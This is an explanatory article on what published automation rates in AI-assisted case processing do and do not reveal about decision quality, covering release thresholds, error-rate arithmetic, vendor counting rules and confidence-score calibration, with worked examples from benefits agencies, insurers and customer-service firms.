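# Automation rates in AI-assisted case processing and what they show about quality

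## How cases pass between software and people

AI-assisted case processing uses software, including machine-learning models, to do some or all of the work of turning a case, such as an application, a claim, a safety report or a customer request, into a decision or a finished record. Benefit agencies, insurers, banks and drug-safety departments process large volumes of cases. Some cases go through without anyone looking at them, and others go to a caseworker. The automation rate is the share that goes through without human review, and organisations often publish it.

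Swedish agencies have issued automated decisions since the 1970s, before current AI. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports that 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019 and that 121 million of them, about 82%, were fully automatic. The systems behind those automatic decisions applied rules that programmers had written in advance and did not use AI. With language models, cases that arrive as letters, scans and free text are now candidates for automation too.

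### The path of one claim

For example, a person claiming help with rent fills in an online form and uploads a tenancy agreement and some payslips. At intake, the system gives the claim a number, records the time and sorts the attachments by type. During data extraction, a model reads the documents and fills in fixed fields such as the monthly rent and gross pay. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice-processing system that at this point gives every field a confidence score, which should track the chance that the value is correct. The invoice system then runs checks that need no AI, such as whether the subtotal plus tax equals the total. A rent claim allows similar checks, such as whether the tenancy began before the period of the claim.

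Next the software applies the benefit rules to the extracted data and recommends a decision, such as paying the claimant a set amount each month from a given date. This step can be much less reliable than extraction. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI on document work in regulated firms, found an accuracy of 1.000 for fixed-field extraction, 0.889 for regulatory categorisation and 0.799 for reconciliation. Extraction can also be less accurate than this when the documents vary a lot. Gosmar and Zenezini counted a document as correct only if every required field was right, and on 100 documents their pipeline reached 92.5% before any human correction and 98.5% with it.

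The system then compares the claim's confidence score with a release threshold. This threshold largely determines the automation rate. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system releases the claim, and the award takes effect and the letter goes out without anyone reviewing either. If the score is below it, the system escalates the claim to a caseworker, who finishes it before anything takes effect. Gosmar and Zenezini say their thresholds are usually 80–90%.

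A release rule can also exclude whole types of case, or consist only of such exclusions. Since 13 December 2025, the US Social Security Administration has completed some applications for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, without a technician. Its staff instruction, *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA) for Standard Medicare-Only Internet Claims (iClaims)*, lists the conditions for a "standard" claim and includes no confidence score. Among other things, the claimant must be a US citizen by birth, live in the country, have a sufficient contribution record of their own and have no earlier claim on file. The software checks each claim against internal records, decides the standard ones and sends the rest to an office with a worksheet of issues that a technician may need to resolve.

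The instruction's version of 30 January 2026 also widened the rule to cover claims filed in any of the seven months of a person's enrolment period, rather than only the first three. A change like that takes more claims away from technicians even if the software is no more accurate. According to the instruction, about 72% of Medicare-only internet claims reach the new processing system, but technicians still finish some of them there, so the figure is not the share that software completes alone. Published rates differ a good deal in what they count.

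An appeal is the last point at which a person may review a case. In New Zealand, according to Waatea News' *Welfare Warning*, people affected by an automated benefit decision must have a way to challenge it, and a human must review the challenge. By then the decision has already taken effect. An appeal also depends on the claimant noticing a mistake and wanting to correct it, and someone whose award is too high has little reason to appeal.

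### Three arrangements

Offices place people at different points on this path. In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every output before it takes effect, so the automation rate is zero however much of the reading and sorting the software does. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs described its claims system to lawmakers in roughly these terms, saying that the system compiles the information and people make the decisions.

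Under the escalation arrangement, a person sees only the cases that the release rule holds back. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a version for yes-or-no decisions that scores each case by the probability that the right answer is yes. The system accepts cases that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. An office can also automate only acceptances or only rejections. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported a plan to renew jobseeker benefits automatically while leaving every refusal to a member of staff, which amounts to keeping only the upper threshold.

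In the third arrangement, every decision the system releases takes effect, and a person later reviews a sample to judge whether those decisions were right. Sampling can show how often the system errs, and it lets the office correct the errors in the sample, but errors in the other cases go uncorrected.

The difference can matter in law. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, human involvement in decisions with significant effects on people counts as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer must also have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. Ad hoc spot-checks are not enough, because some decisions are never checked. It is also not enough for a bank to set credit limits automatically and have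 a person look at a case only when the customer challenges the result.

"Human in the loop" is a looser term. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society's *AI under supervision* (2024) applies it even to people who clean training data before any case arrives. For interpreting an automation rate, it is more useful to limit the term to processes in which a person can approve, change or reject the AI output on some or all cases before it takes effect. Full approval and escalation both meet this definition, but sampling after release meets it only if the office combines it with one of them.

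### From two error rates to one

Three quantities describe how an office with escalation performs. The automation rate, r, is the share of all cases entering the workflow that are released. The released-error rate, e, is the share of released cases that an expert who examined them would judge wrong. The human-stream error rate, h, is the share of escalated cases that are still wrong after a person finishes them.

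Suppose N cases come in. The system releases rN of them, and e·rN of those are wrong. People finish the other (1 − r)N, of which h·(1 − r)N are wrong. Adding the two groups of wrong cases and dividing by N gives the error rate of the whole office:

overall error = r·e + (1 − r)·h

The same split appears in research papers under other names. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a system that hands some cases to an expert, and splits the system's expected accuracy into a human term and a machine term. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines one loss for documents that the system accepts automatically and a residual loss for documents that people review. The residual loss includes reviewer error and unresolved ambiguity. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers for simplicity, which sets h to zero.

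In this hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, releases 80% of them and has a human-stream error rate of 4%. The two columns below differ only in the released-error rate.

| | e = 1% | e = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 80% | 80% |
| Released claims | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong released claims | 80 | 480 |
| Escalated claims | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong escalated claims | 80 | 80 |
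| All wrong claims | 160 | 560 |
| Overall error | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The office in the second column issues six times as many wrong decisions without review as the office in the first, yet both have an automation rate of 80%. A reader can't tell from that rate which office they are dealing with.

Errors in the claims that people finish also affect the overall error rate. With e at 1%, half of all the wrong claims come from the fifth of the work that people finished, and an office that assumed its reviewers were perfect would estimate its overall error rate at 0.8% instead of 1.6%. If the release rule works as intended, caseworkers receive the harder claims, so their 4% error rate against the software's 1% doesn't show that the software is better at the job.

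The overall error rate and the automation rate are also not enough to calculate e. Suppose a survey of all claims shows that 5.6% are wrong, and the logs show that r is 80%. If h is 4%, then e is 6%, but if h is 12%, then e is 4%. To find e, someone has to examine at least one of the two streams separately.

### Why the automation rate is the figure that gets out

Finding r takes almost no effort, because the system already records when each case arrived, which route it took and whether a member of staff opened it. A query on that log returns the count, and volume figures come from the same log. GovCIO Media's *SSA cuts wait times claims backlog through tech modernization* reports that the Social Security Administration has put more than 340,000 Medicare claims through what it calls Straight Through Processing. A log can supply that figure without anyone checking whether the awards were correct.

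To measure e, someone has to judge cases by going back to the evidence. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this every year for its benefits as a whole. For DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*, staff drew about 12,900 claims at random, checked the records, then contacted the claimants to arrange a review and asked for documents such as tenancy agreements and bank details. The sample covered 0.05% of the claims for the benefits under review. The work is also slow. According to DWP's *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*, specially trained staff outside the normal process carried out one recent round of reviews between September 2024 and October 2025. DWP samples claims in general, so its results correspond to the overall error rate. To measure e, an office has to draw an audit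 sample from its released cases.

Many organisations do not get that far, even with simpler systems than AI. The Swedish auditors could report the number of fully automated decisions to the nearest million, but found that the agencies they examined did far too little to check whether those decisions were correct. Services Australia, which pays the age pension, calculates each person's rate with a rule-based system more than 40 years old. An internal review of January 2025, cited by the Australian National Audit Office, found that the agency had no process for calculating those payments independently. The agency trained its staff to trust the system's figures and gave them little practice in working out a rate by hand. Incorrect age pension payments from all causes are estimated at 5 billion Australian dollars over three years, but for the reason given above, this total does not isolate errors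 in the automatic calculation.

### What the automation rate measures

Even so, r is useful. The *Automated Decision-Making Standard* (2026) from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development defines automation as replacing repeatable processes "in order to reduce dependency on manual actions or interventions", and r is a fair measure of that reduction. In the invented office, 8,000 claims a month need no caseworker.

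The automation rate, r, also affects how many cases the office can handle. If staff can finish S escalated cases a month, the office can handle S/(1 − r) cases a month. With S at 2,000, that is 10,000 cases at an automation rate of 80% and 20,000 at 90%. The last few points of automation are therefore worth far more to a manager than the first few, which may explain some of the pressure to raise the rate. This assumes that escalated cases take as long as before, but they probably take longer once the software handles the easy ones.

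The saving in hours can differ widely from r. Gosmar and Zenezini report that people take about 45 seconds to review each flagged document, against about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. At those speeds, 10,000 invoices would take 333 hours by hand. If the software released 80% of them without review, people would need 25 hours to review the remaining 2,000. If people instead reviewed all 10,000, they would need 125 hours, which still saves more than 60% of the time at an automation rate of zero. Benefit claims take much longer than invoices, so only the proportions apply to them, and only roughly.

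Auditing automated cases returns some of the work to people. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) models a fraud team that may automate only when its audits have produced enough evidence, and it counts those audits as human workload. On one dataset, with verdicts arriving three periods late, people reviewed 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%. Raising the audit rate to 10% lowered that share to 23.2%, presumably because better evidence let the team automate sooner, but an audit rate of 30% raised it to 37.6%. On two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly every case. If the invented benefits office audited a tenth of its released claims, staff would review 800 of them each month in addition to the 2,000 escalated claims, raising their share of all claims from 20% to 28%.

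## Working out what an automation rate counts

Organisations often publish something other than released cases divided by all cases that entered the workflow. Benefit agencies and insurers report "straight-through" or "touchless" processing, which usually means that a case went from arrival to decision without anyone handling it. Customer-service companies report containment, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person. They also report resolution, the share in which the AI solved the customer's problem or the company assumes that it did. Five questions establish what most of these figures count:

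1. Which cases are in the denominator?
2. Does a case that a person approved with one click count as automated?
3. Is the unit a step or a whole case?
4. Does the organisation take out cases that customers reopened or abandoned?
5. Does the rate combine approvals and refusals?

### One insurer's log

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month. It excludes 1,000 before the AI sees them, perhaps because they arrived on paper or involve an injury. Of the other 9,000, the system releases 6,300 untouched, staff approve 900 with one click, and people handle 1,800 in the ordinary way. Customers later reopen 300 of the released claims. The insurer could publish any of these rates from that log:

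| What the insurer counts | Division | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released and one-click claims, out of claims the AI saw | (6,300 + 900) / 9,000 | 80% |
| Released claims, out of claims the AI saw | 6,300 / 9,000 | 70% |
| Released claims, out of all claims received | 6,300 / 10,000 | 63% |
| Released claims that stayed closed, out of all claims received | (6,300 − 300) / 10,000 | 60% |

All four figures are calculated correctly, but only the 63% is r. Dividing by 9,000 is reasonable for measuring how well the software handles the claims it is given. For staffing, the denominator has to be 10,000, because people must still deal with the excluded claims. They handle 2,800 claims in full, click through another 900 and get 300 back. A manager who mistook the 80% for r would expect them to deal with only 2,000.

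The denominator can also shrink because of timing. Released claims finish within minutes, while those that people handle can take weeks. If half of the 2,800 claims that people handle in full are still open at the end of the month, the insurer has finished 8,600 claims, and the automation rate is 6,300 out of 8,600, or 73%. The rate falls back to 63% once staff finish the rest.

The 900 one-click claims don't belong in the numerator of r, because a person approved each of them before it took effect. (Whether a two-second click is a real review is a separate question that can't be answered by counting clicks.) Including them distorts the result when someone uses r to calculate an overall error rate. If experts find 2% of the untouched claims wrong and 5% of all the others, and r is 63%, the overall error rate is 0.63 × 2% + 0.37 × 5%, or 3.11%, which is 311 wrong claims. Putting 80% into the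 same formula gives 2.6%, or 260 claims, which is 51 too few even though both error rates are right.

Subtracting the 300 reopened claims gives a rough idea of how much automated work came back, but the result depends on how long the insurer waits, because last month's rate will keep falling as customers reopen more claims. Reopened claims should stay in the group that auditors sample. If 126 of the 6,300 released claims are wrong, e is 2%. If customers reopen 80 of those 126 and the insurer then drops all 300 reopened claims, 46 wrong claims remain among 6,000, and e appears to be under 0.8%.

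### Steps and whole cases

A vendor can truthfully report that its software automates 95% of steps when far fewer cases go through untouched. Take a claim with five steps: sorting the documents, extracting the data, checking the policy, setting the amount and sending the payment. Suppose the software completes each step without help 95% of the time, and needing help at one step makes it no more or less likely to need help at another. The chance that a claim gets through all five is then

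0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

so about 77% of claims go through end to end, and a person has to step in somewhere on the other 23%. With ten such steps the figure drops to about 60%. For 95% of five-step claims to go through untouched, the software would have to manage each step about 99% of the time.

Real steps are seldom independent. A blurred scan can cause trouble in sorting, extraction and checking, so problems cluster in the same claims, and more claims go through untouched than if the steps were independent. At one extreme, the same 5% of claims need help at all five steps, and 95% go through untouched. At the other, no claim needs help twice, so 25% of claims need it once and 75% go through untouched. A step rate of 95% can therefore mean a case rate anywhere from 75% to 95%. Operators can find a system's actual case rate by using its log to count the cases no one touched.

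Some providers charge for each step their software completes. Intercom used to charge for resolutions by its customer-service AI agent, Fin, and now charges for "outcomes". It counts an outcome when Fin completes an action that the business configured, which can be handing a complex conversation to a person along with the details collected so far. Its competitor Zendesk classes a conversation like that as an "assisted escalation" and doesn't deduct it from the client's paid allowance. The software did something useful in that conversation, but r treats it as an escalated case, so a business that divided its outcomes by its conversations would wrongly count it as automated.

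### Reopened and abandoned conversations

An insurance claim ends in a decision, but a customer-service conversation may just stop. The customer might have got what they needed or given up. Providers have to decide how to count these conversations, and they define this fairly explicitly.

Intercom counts a resolution when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). According to the Fin help pages, a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm, and Fin must have answered an actual query, not just a greeting. Intercom reports the confirmed and assumed rates separately, along with an involvement rate for the conversations in which Fin took part. A business that uses Fin can therefore see how much of its resolution rate comes from assumed resolutions, though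 this isn't visible to someone outside the business who sees only the total.

A resolution can also include work by staff. Under rules that Intercom published in 2025, a conversation still counted as resolved after a human colleague joined it, as long as Fin had already given an answer and the customer had not asked for more help or for a person. Intercom had misstated this rule at an event. It posted a correction on its forum after a customer, bosbeest, objected in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that staff join a chat only to solve the customer's problem.

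The required length of silence also varies. SparrowDesk (2026), a smaller provider, requires 24 hours without a further exchange, and Zendesk requires 72. Under Zendesk's May 2026 rules, a large language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The client pays for conversations that pass, called "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, called "contained resolutions". This is an improvement on counting silence alone, but the check covers only the text of the conversation, so it cannot detect that a promised refund never arrived.

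Zendesk's earlier rules, from 2024, were looser. For chatbots, the AI check tested whether the bot's response was relevant, which is an easier standard to meet than solving the problem. Some automatic replies to emailed requests counted as resolutions if neither the customer nor a member of staff replied within 72 hours. One client complained on a Zendesk forum that its out-of-hours message, a notice with a link to a form, was being counted as an automated resolution. Customers couldn't reach staff through the chat at that hour, so they had little choice but to leave. Any containment rate has this weakness to some degree, because a company can raise it by making the button for a human agent harder to find.

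Customers who come back through a new conversation or another channel are harder to count than customers who reopen the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user on Intercom's forum asked about customers who switch channels. The user understood that Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, even in a later billing period. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), another user asked for a report on customers who start a new conversation within a set time, because the existing reports covered only reopened ones.

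Counting conversations instead of customers can raise the resolution rate. Suppose 100 customers each bring one problem, the AI answers all of them, and nobody asks for a person. The next day, 30 come back because the answer didn't work, and a person helps them. If they reopen their old conversations and the provider no longer counts those as resolved, the rate is 70%. If they start new ones, the log has 130 conversations and 100 resolutions, so the rate is 77%. Counting by customer gives 70% in both cases, but Zendesk, for example, stated in its 2024 rules that it counted by conversation.

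### Klarna's two-thirds

The Swedish payments company Klarna published one of the best-known automation figures in customer service. In February 2024, it announced that its chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *Klarna* gives more of the company's claims for the first month: 2.3 million conversations, customer satisfaction on a par with human agents, a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, and customer errands completed in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

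The denominator is chats, so it presumably excludes phone calls and emails. The numerator is the conversations the assistant had. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these went on to a person or how many customers abandoned, so the two-thirds looks more like an involvement rate than a containment or resolution rate. In May 2025 a spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that the assistant handled two-thirds of all customer inquiries, which seems to be the same fraction with a wider denominator.

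The comparison with 700 staff also needs care. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations, each would handle about 3,300 a month, or roughly 150 per working day, which is one every three minutes or so. If errands used to take 11 minutes, either agents dealt with several chats at once, or many of the conversations were too short to take much of an agent's time. In the second case, two-thirds of the chats would account for much less than two-thirds of the work. The drop in repeat inquiries is closer to a measure of quality, but it is hard to interpret without a starting level, because falls from 20% to 15% and from 4% to 3% are both drops of 25%.

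In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had gone too far. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to have the option of a human. Klarna began a pilot with two remote agents, who chose their own hours, and hoped that such staff would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

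This was a partial retreat. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelance agents, it was still not replacing employees who left. CX Dive reported that Klarna's results for the first quarter of 2025 showed customer-service costs per transaction down from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, and the company said that customer satisfaction had held steady. By the third quarter, Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with doing the work of 853 agents and saving $60 million. But Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive, while its revenue grew by 26%. In early 2026, he expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

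Steady satisfaction and "lower quality" are hard to reconcile. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle more complicated questions. She added that many questions are simple and repetitive, and that AI agents generally answer those well. The average satisfaction score could therefore be good even if service on difficult questions was poor. None of these accounts includes a published error rate from Klarna that would settle the matter. They do show that the company repeated its two-thirds figure in the same month that its chief executive said quality had suffered.

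### Approvals and refusals

A single rate can also combine decisions with very different consequences. US health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told journalists that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have also said that they never use AI to deny care.

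Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that these statements are technically true. She said the insurers' software approves requests that look straightforward and low-risk, and sends the rest to a clinician, who may refuse them. "Technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway," she said. Her firm has a stake in these disputes because it manages billing for hospitals and doctors, who are on the other side from the insurers, but her account doesn't contradict theirs. New Zealand's plan for jobseeker renewals divides the work in the same way.

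Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests. Its software approves 7,000, and clinicians review the other 3,000, approving 2,100 and refusing 900.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by software | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Share automated | 77% | 0% | 70% |

The insurer can truthfully claim that AI refused no one, but all 900 refusals came from the requests that the software picked out, 30% of which were refused.

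In this arrangement, the released-error rate counts only wrong approvals. An audit of the 7,000 released cases could find treatment that the insurer should not have covered, but not patients whom it wrongly refused, because those patients are all among the 900. At a different insurer, the same 70% might consist of 6,400 automatic approvals and 600 automatic refusals, and an audit of released cases would have to look for both kinds of mistake. A reader therefore needs separate automation rates for approvals and refusals. Sutter asks insurers for more, including approval, denial and overturn rates by type of service, both for requests that went to a clinician and for those that didn't. According to TechTarget, most insurers do not publish that level of detail.

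Her own firm is working with a national insurer on "touchless" authorisations, in which no one on either side handles the request and the answer comes back within an hour. She puts the success rate at 92%, but doesn't specify whether success means an approval or simply an answer without human help. The figure covers only radiology, a high-volume specialty, and the firm has not yet extended the process to other kinds of care.

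### A changing mix of cases

If radiology requests are easier to automate than most, a 92% automation rate for them is not a reliable estimate of the rate for all requests. The same problem arises within one organisation over time, because the automation rate r is an average over whatever cases arrive.

Suppose a system releases 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. In January, 60% of cases are easy, so the automation rate, r, is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%. By June, 80% of cases are easy, so r is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. Nobody has changed the software or the release rule. A hailstorm that brought in thousands of near-identical claims for dented cars could change the mix of cases this way, or a new online form that attracted more simple requests.

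A shift in the mix can hide a decline as well. If the system had deteriorated by June, so that it released only 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, r would still be 70%, exactly as in January. (Error rates are open to the same distortion.)

The office can correct for this by calculating the rate for each type of case and applying every month's rates to one fixed mix. With January's mix of 60/40, the unchanged system scores 70% in both months, so the whole ten-point rise came from the change in the mix of cases. The deteriorated system scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, so its decline is visible. The office has to sort cases into types by something it knows when they arrive, such as the kind of claim or the number of documents. If "hard" just means that the system escalated the case, the calculation is circular.

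An office can also change the mix by excluding more cases before they reach the AI. With January's mix, the AI releases 7,000 of 10,000 cases. If the office sends 2,000 of the 4,000 hard cases straight to staff, the AI receives 8,000 cases and releases 5,400 easy ones and 800 hard ones, or 6,200 in all. The automation rate rises from 70% to 77.5% as a share of the cases the AI receives, but falls to 62% as a share of all arrivals, and staff have 3,800 cases to finish instead of 3,000.

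## How a confidence threshold sets the rate

An office can raise its automation rate by lowering the release threshold, even if its cases get no easier. The change takes a few seconds and does not make the software more accurate.

Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for releasing cases according to a confidence score. They call the share released "coverage" and the error rate among released cases "selective risk". If the system scores every case that enters the workflow, coverage is the automation rate r and selective risk is the released-error rate e.

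The idea is much older than current AI. C. K. Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, as Doku recounts in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). Chow's reject rule withholds a decision when even the most likely answer is too uncertain to be worth the risk. *READY or Not* (2026) places the accept-or-escalate step in companies' AI agents in the same tradition.

### The curve behind the rate

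If an office starts with a very high threshold, lowers it step by step and records r and e each time, it gets a risk-coverage curve. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) includes such a curve for a small language model's answers to 1,218 test prompts. Three points on it are:

| Share released | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Error among released |
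|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |

The last 243 answers contain 64 of the 89 errors, so about 26% of them are wrong. Going from 80% to 100% automation would look like a rise in the error rate from 2.6% to 7.3%, but the answers added at that stage are wrong about one time in four. (The paper gives no margin of error for these points, so the zero in the first row doesn't show that such answers are always right.)

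The same thing happens with documents. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) used language models to label findings in chest X-ray reports and tested several sets of thresholds on 255 reports. The loosest set released 228 reports, or 89%, and their labels had an average match score of 0.867 against expert labels. With the same models, a stricter set released 140 reports, or 55%, with a match score of 0.919. For findings that the radiologist described as uncertain, no threshold reached even the lowest target score of 0.80, so the researchers' rule was to send any report with such a label to a person.

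Raising the threshold doesn't always make the released cases more accurate. Doku proves that it never makes them less accurate if and only if the cases in any band of scores are on average no more accurate than the cases scoring above that band. In a test on film ratings, he used the number of past observations as the confidence score and then applied the system to a later period. Raising the threshold lowered accuracy as many times as it did when the system picked cases at random. The system had plenty of data on some films and users, but the data was out of date. A benefits office could have this problem after the rules change, when the software gives its highest confidence scores to the kinds of claim that appeared most often in its data under the old rules.

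### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct, so that about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Separately, it discriminates well if correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones.

Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. The simplest calibrated score is 0.80 for every case, because 80% of the cases with that score are correct. This score is useless for routing because a threshold of 0.80 or lower releases every case, including the 200 errors, and any higher threshold releases none.

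A second score gives 0.98 to 600 of the cases, of which 588 are right, and 0.53 to the other 400, of which 212 are right. This score is also calibrated, but it lets the office release 60% of cases with an error rate of 2%.

Now suppose a third score gives 0.70 to those 600 cases and 0.20 to the other 400. It is badly calibrated, but it ranks the cases in the same order as the second score, so a threshold of 0.70 releases the same 600 cases with the same 12 errors. An office would find this out by testing the threshold on cases with known answers. If it took the 0.70 at face value instead, it would expect 180 errors and probably release nothing.

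Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. A statistician can take a sample of cases with known answers and fit a curve that converts each score into the observed chance of being correct. The conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't repair poor discrimination. A vendor's statement that its scores are "well calibrated" therefore gives little indication of how many cases the office can safely release.

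### Setting the threshold from costs

An office can choose its threshold by comparing the cost of releasing a case with the cost of escalating it. Let p be the chance that the output is correct, L the loss from an error that takes effect, c the cost of a review and k the chance that the output is still wrong after review.

Releasing the case costs (1 − p)·L on average. Escalating it costs c for the review, plus k·L for the errors that remain afterwards. The office should release the case when

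(1 − p)·L < c + k·L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the break-even threshold:

p* = 1 − k − c/L

Suppose an error costs 500, a review costs 10, and 2% of reviewed cases still end in error (k = 0.02). The threshold p* is then 1 − 10/500 − 0.02, or 0.96. If the probability p that the AI's output is correct is 0.97, releasing the case costs 15 on average and escalating it costs 20, so it should be released. At p = 0.95, releasing costs 25 and escalating still costs 20, so a person should review the case.

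If an error costs 5,000, p* rises only to 0.978. However large the loss, the threshold can't go above 1 − k, here 0.98, because a reviewer who leaves 2% of cases wrong is no better than an output with a 2% chance of being wrong. Assuming perfect reviewers (k = 0) raises the two thresholds to 0.98 and 0.998, which sends people cases they handle no better than the software. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also includes both the cost of review and the expert's error rate in its break-even thresholds. It contrasts this with conformal risk control, a family of methods that keep errors below a set limit without explicitly weighing those costs.

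Estimating k requires checking reviewers' finished work on cases near the threshold. These cases may be easier or harder for people than the average escalated case, so the human-stream error rate h is only a rough substitute. If people leave 10% of the borderline cases wrong, the first threshold drops from 0.96 to 0.88. The formula also needs p to be a real probability, so calibration matters here, though it didn't for ranking.

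The break-even threshold applies to each case, while an error tolerance α applies to the average of all released cases. Suppose an office has 8,000 cases with a 99% chance of being correct and 1,000 with a 90% chance. Releasing all 9,000 produces 80 + 100 = 180 errors, or 2%, which satisfies an α of 2%. But if L is 500, each of the 1,000 weaker cases costs 50 to release and only 20 to escalate. Releasing them costs the office an extra 30,000, which appears in the published figures only as a higher automation rate.

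### Thresholds for yes and no

In decisions such as whether to approve a claim, wrong approvals and wrong refusals can do very different amounts of harm. An office can allow for this by setting two thresholds, an upper one for approving and a lower one for refusing. Let q be the probability that the right answer is yes.

If reviewers are perfect, the same reasoning puts the upper threshold at 1 − c/L, where L is the loss from a wrong approval, and the lower one at c/L, where L is the loss from a wrong refusal. With a review cost of 10, a loss of 500 for a wrong approval and a loss of 2,000 for a wrong refusal, the system approves when q is at least 0.98 and refuses when q is at most 0.005. As the loss from a wrong refusal grows, the lower threshold approaches zero and the system refuses almost no one by itself. New Zealand's plan to leave every refusal of a jobseeker renewal to staff has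 the same effect.

Muric and Minton instead start from the number of reviews that staff can do. If both kinds of error matter equally, reviewing a case with q at 0.5 prevents an error half the time, compared with one time in 20 when q is 0.95. A fixed number of reviews therefore prevents the most errors when staff review the cases with q closest to 0.5. These results come from simulations with perfectly calibrated scores, so real gains from review would probably be smaller.

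With a fixed review budget, staffing determines the automation rate. An office that receives 10,000 cases a month and can review 2,000 will report a rate of 80% every month, whether the software is improving or deteriorating. If the software becomes less certain, more cases get middling confidence scores, and the office releases some that it would previously have reviewed. The error rate then rises while the automation rate stays at 80%.

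### Eight scores on the same answers

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how much the choice of confidence score matters. They had a small language model with 2 billion parameters answer 10,705 questions, and graded the answers automatically against reference answers. All but 164 of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer appears in a passage supplied with the question. The model got 81% right, so a 100% automation rate would have meant 81% accuracy.

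The researchers then compared eight confidence scores. For each, they found the threshold that released the most answers while keeping the accuracy of those answers at or above a target. The best score came from a simple classifier that used the model's internal state after each answer and was trained on about 75,000 graded answers. They also tested the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, classifiers that used only the text, and a separate model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. For the AI judge, they had the same small model grade each answer in a second call. They also asked the model to state its confidence as it answered.

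The table shows six of the eight. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the observed accuracy, so lower is better.

| Score | Calibration error | Released at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average word probability | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
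| Yes-or-no probability model | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AI judge | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three scores with the lowest calibration error released almost no answers at 95% accuracy. The judge's scores and the stated confidence were mostly close to the model's overall accuracy, much like the useless score of 0.80 for every case. They also took few distinct values, 13 for the judge and 8 for the stated confidence, so moving the threshold added or removed many answers at once.

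The best score was poorly calibrated, but it erred on the cautious side by understating how likely answers were to be correct. Its threshold for 95% accuracy was 0.53, which someone who read the score as a probability would have rejected as too low. At that threshold, 43% of the answers left for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the score directed reviewers towards the errors. Rescaling the score cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers.

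Testing a threshold on the same answers used to choose it can make the result look better than it is. When the researchers chose the threshold on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth, in rotation, the best score still released 61.9% of answers and met its target. One text-only classifier, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-back answers, an error rate of 5.8% instead of the intended 3%. Passing this check does not give a statistical guarantee about future cases; that requires a formal test before the office approves a threshold.

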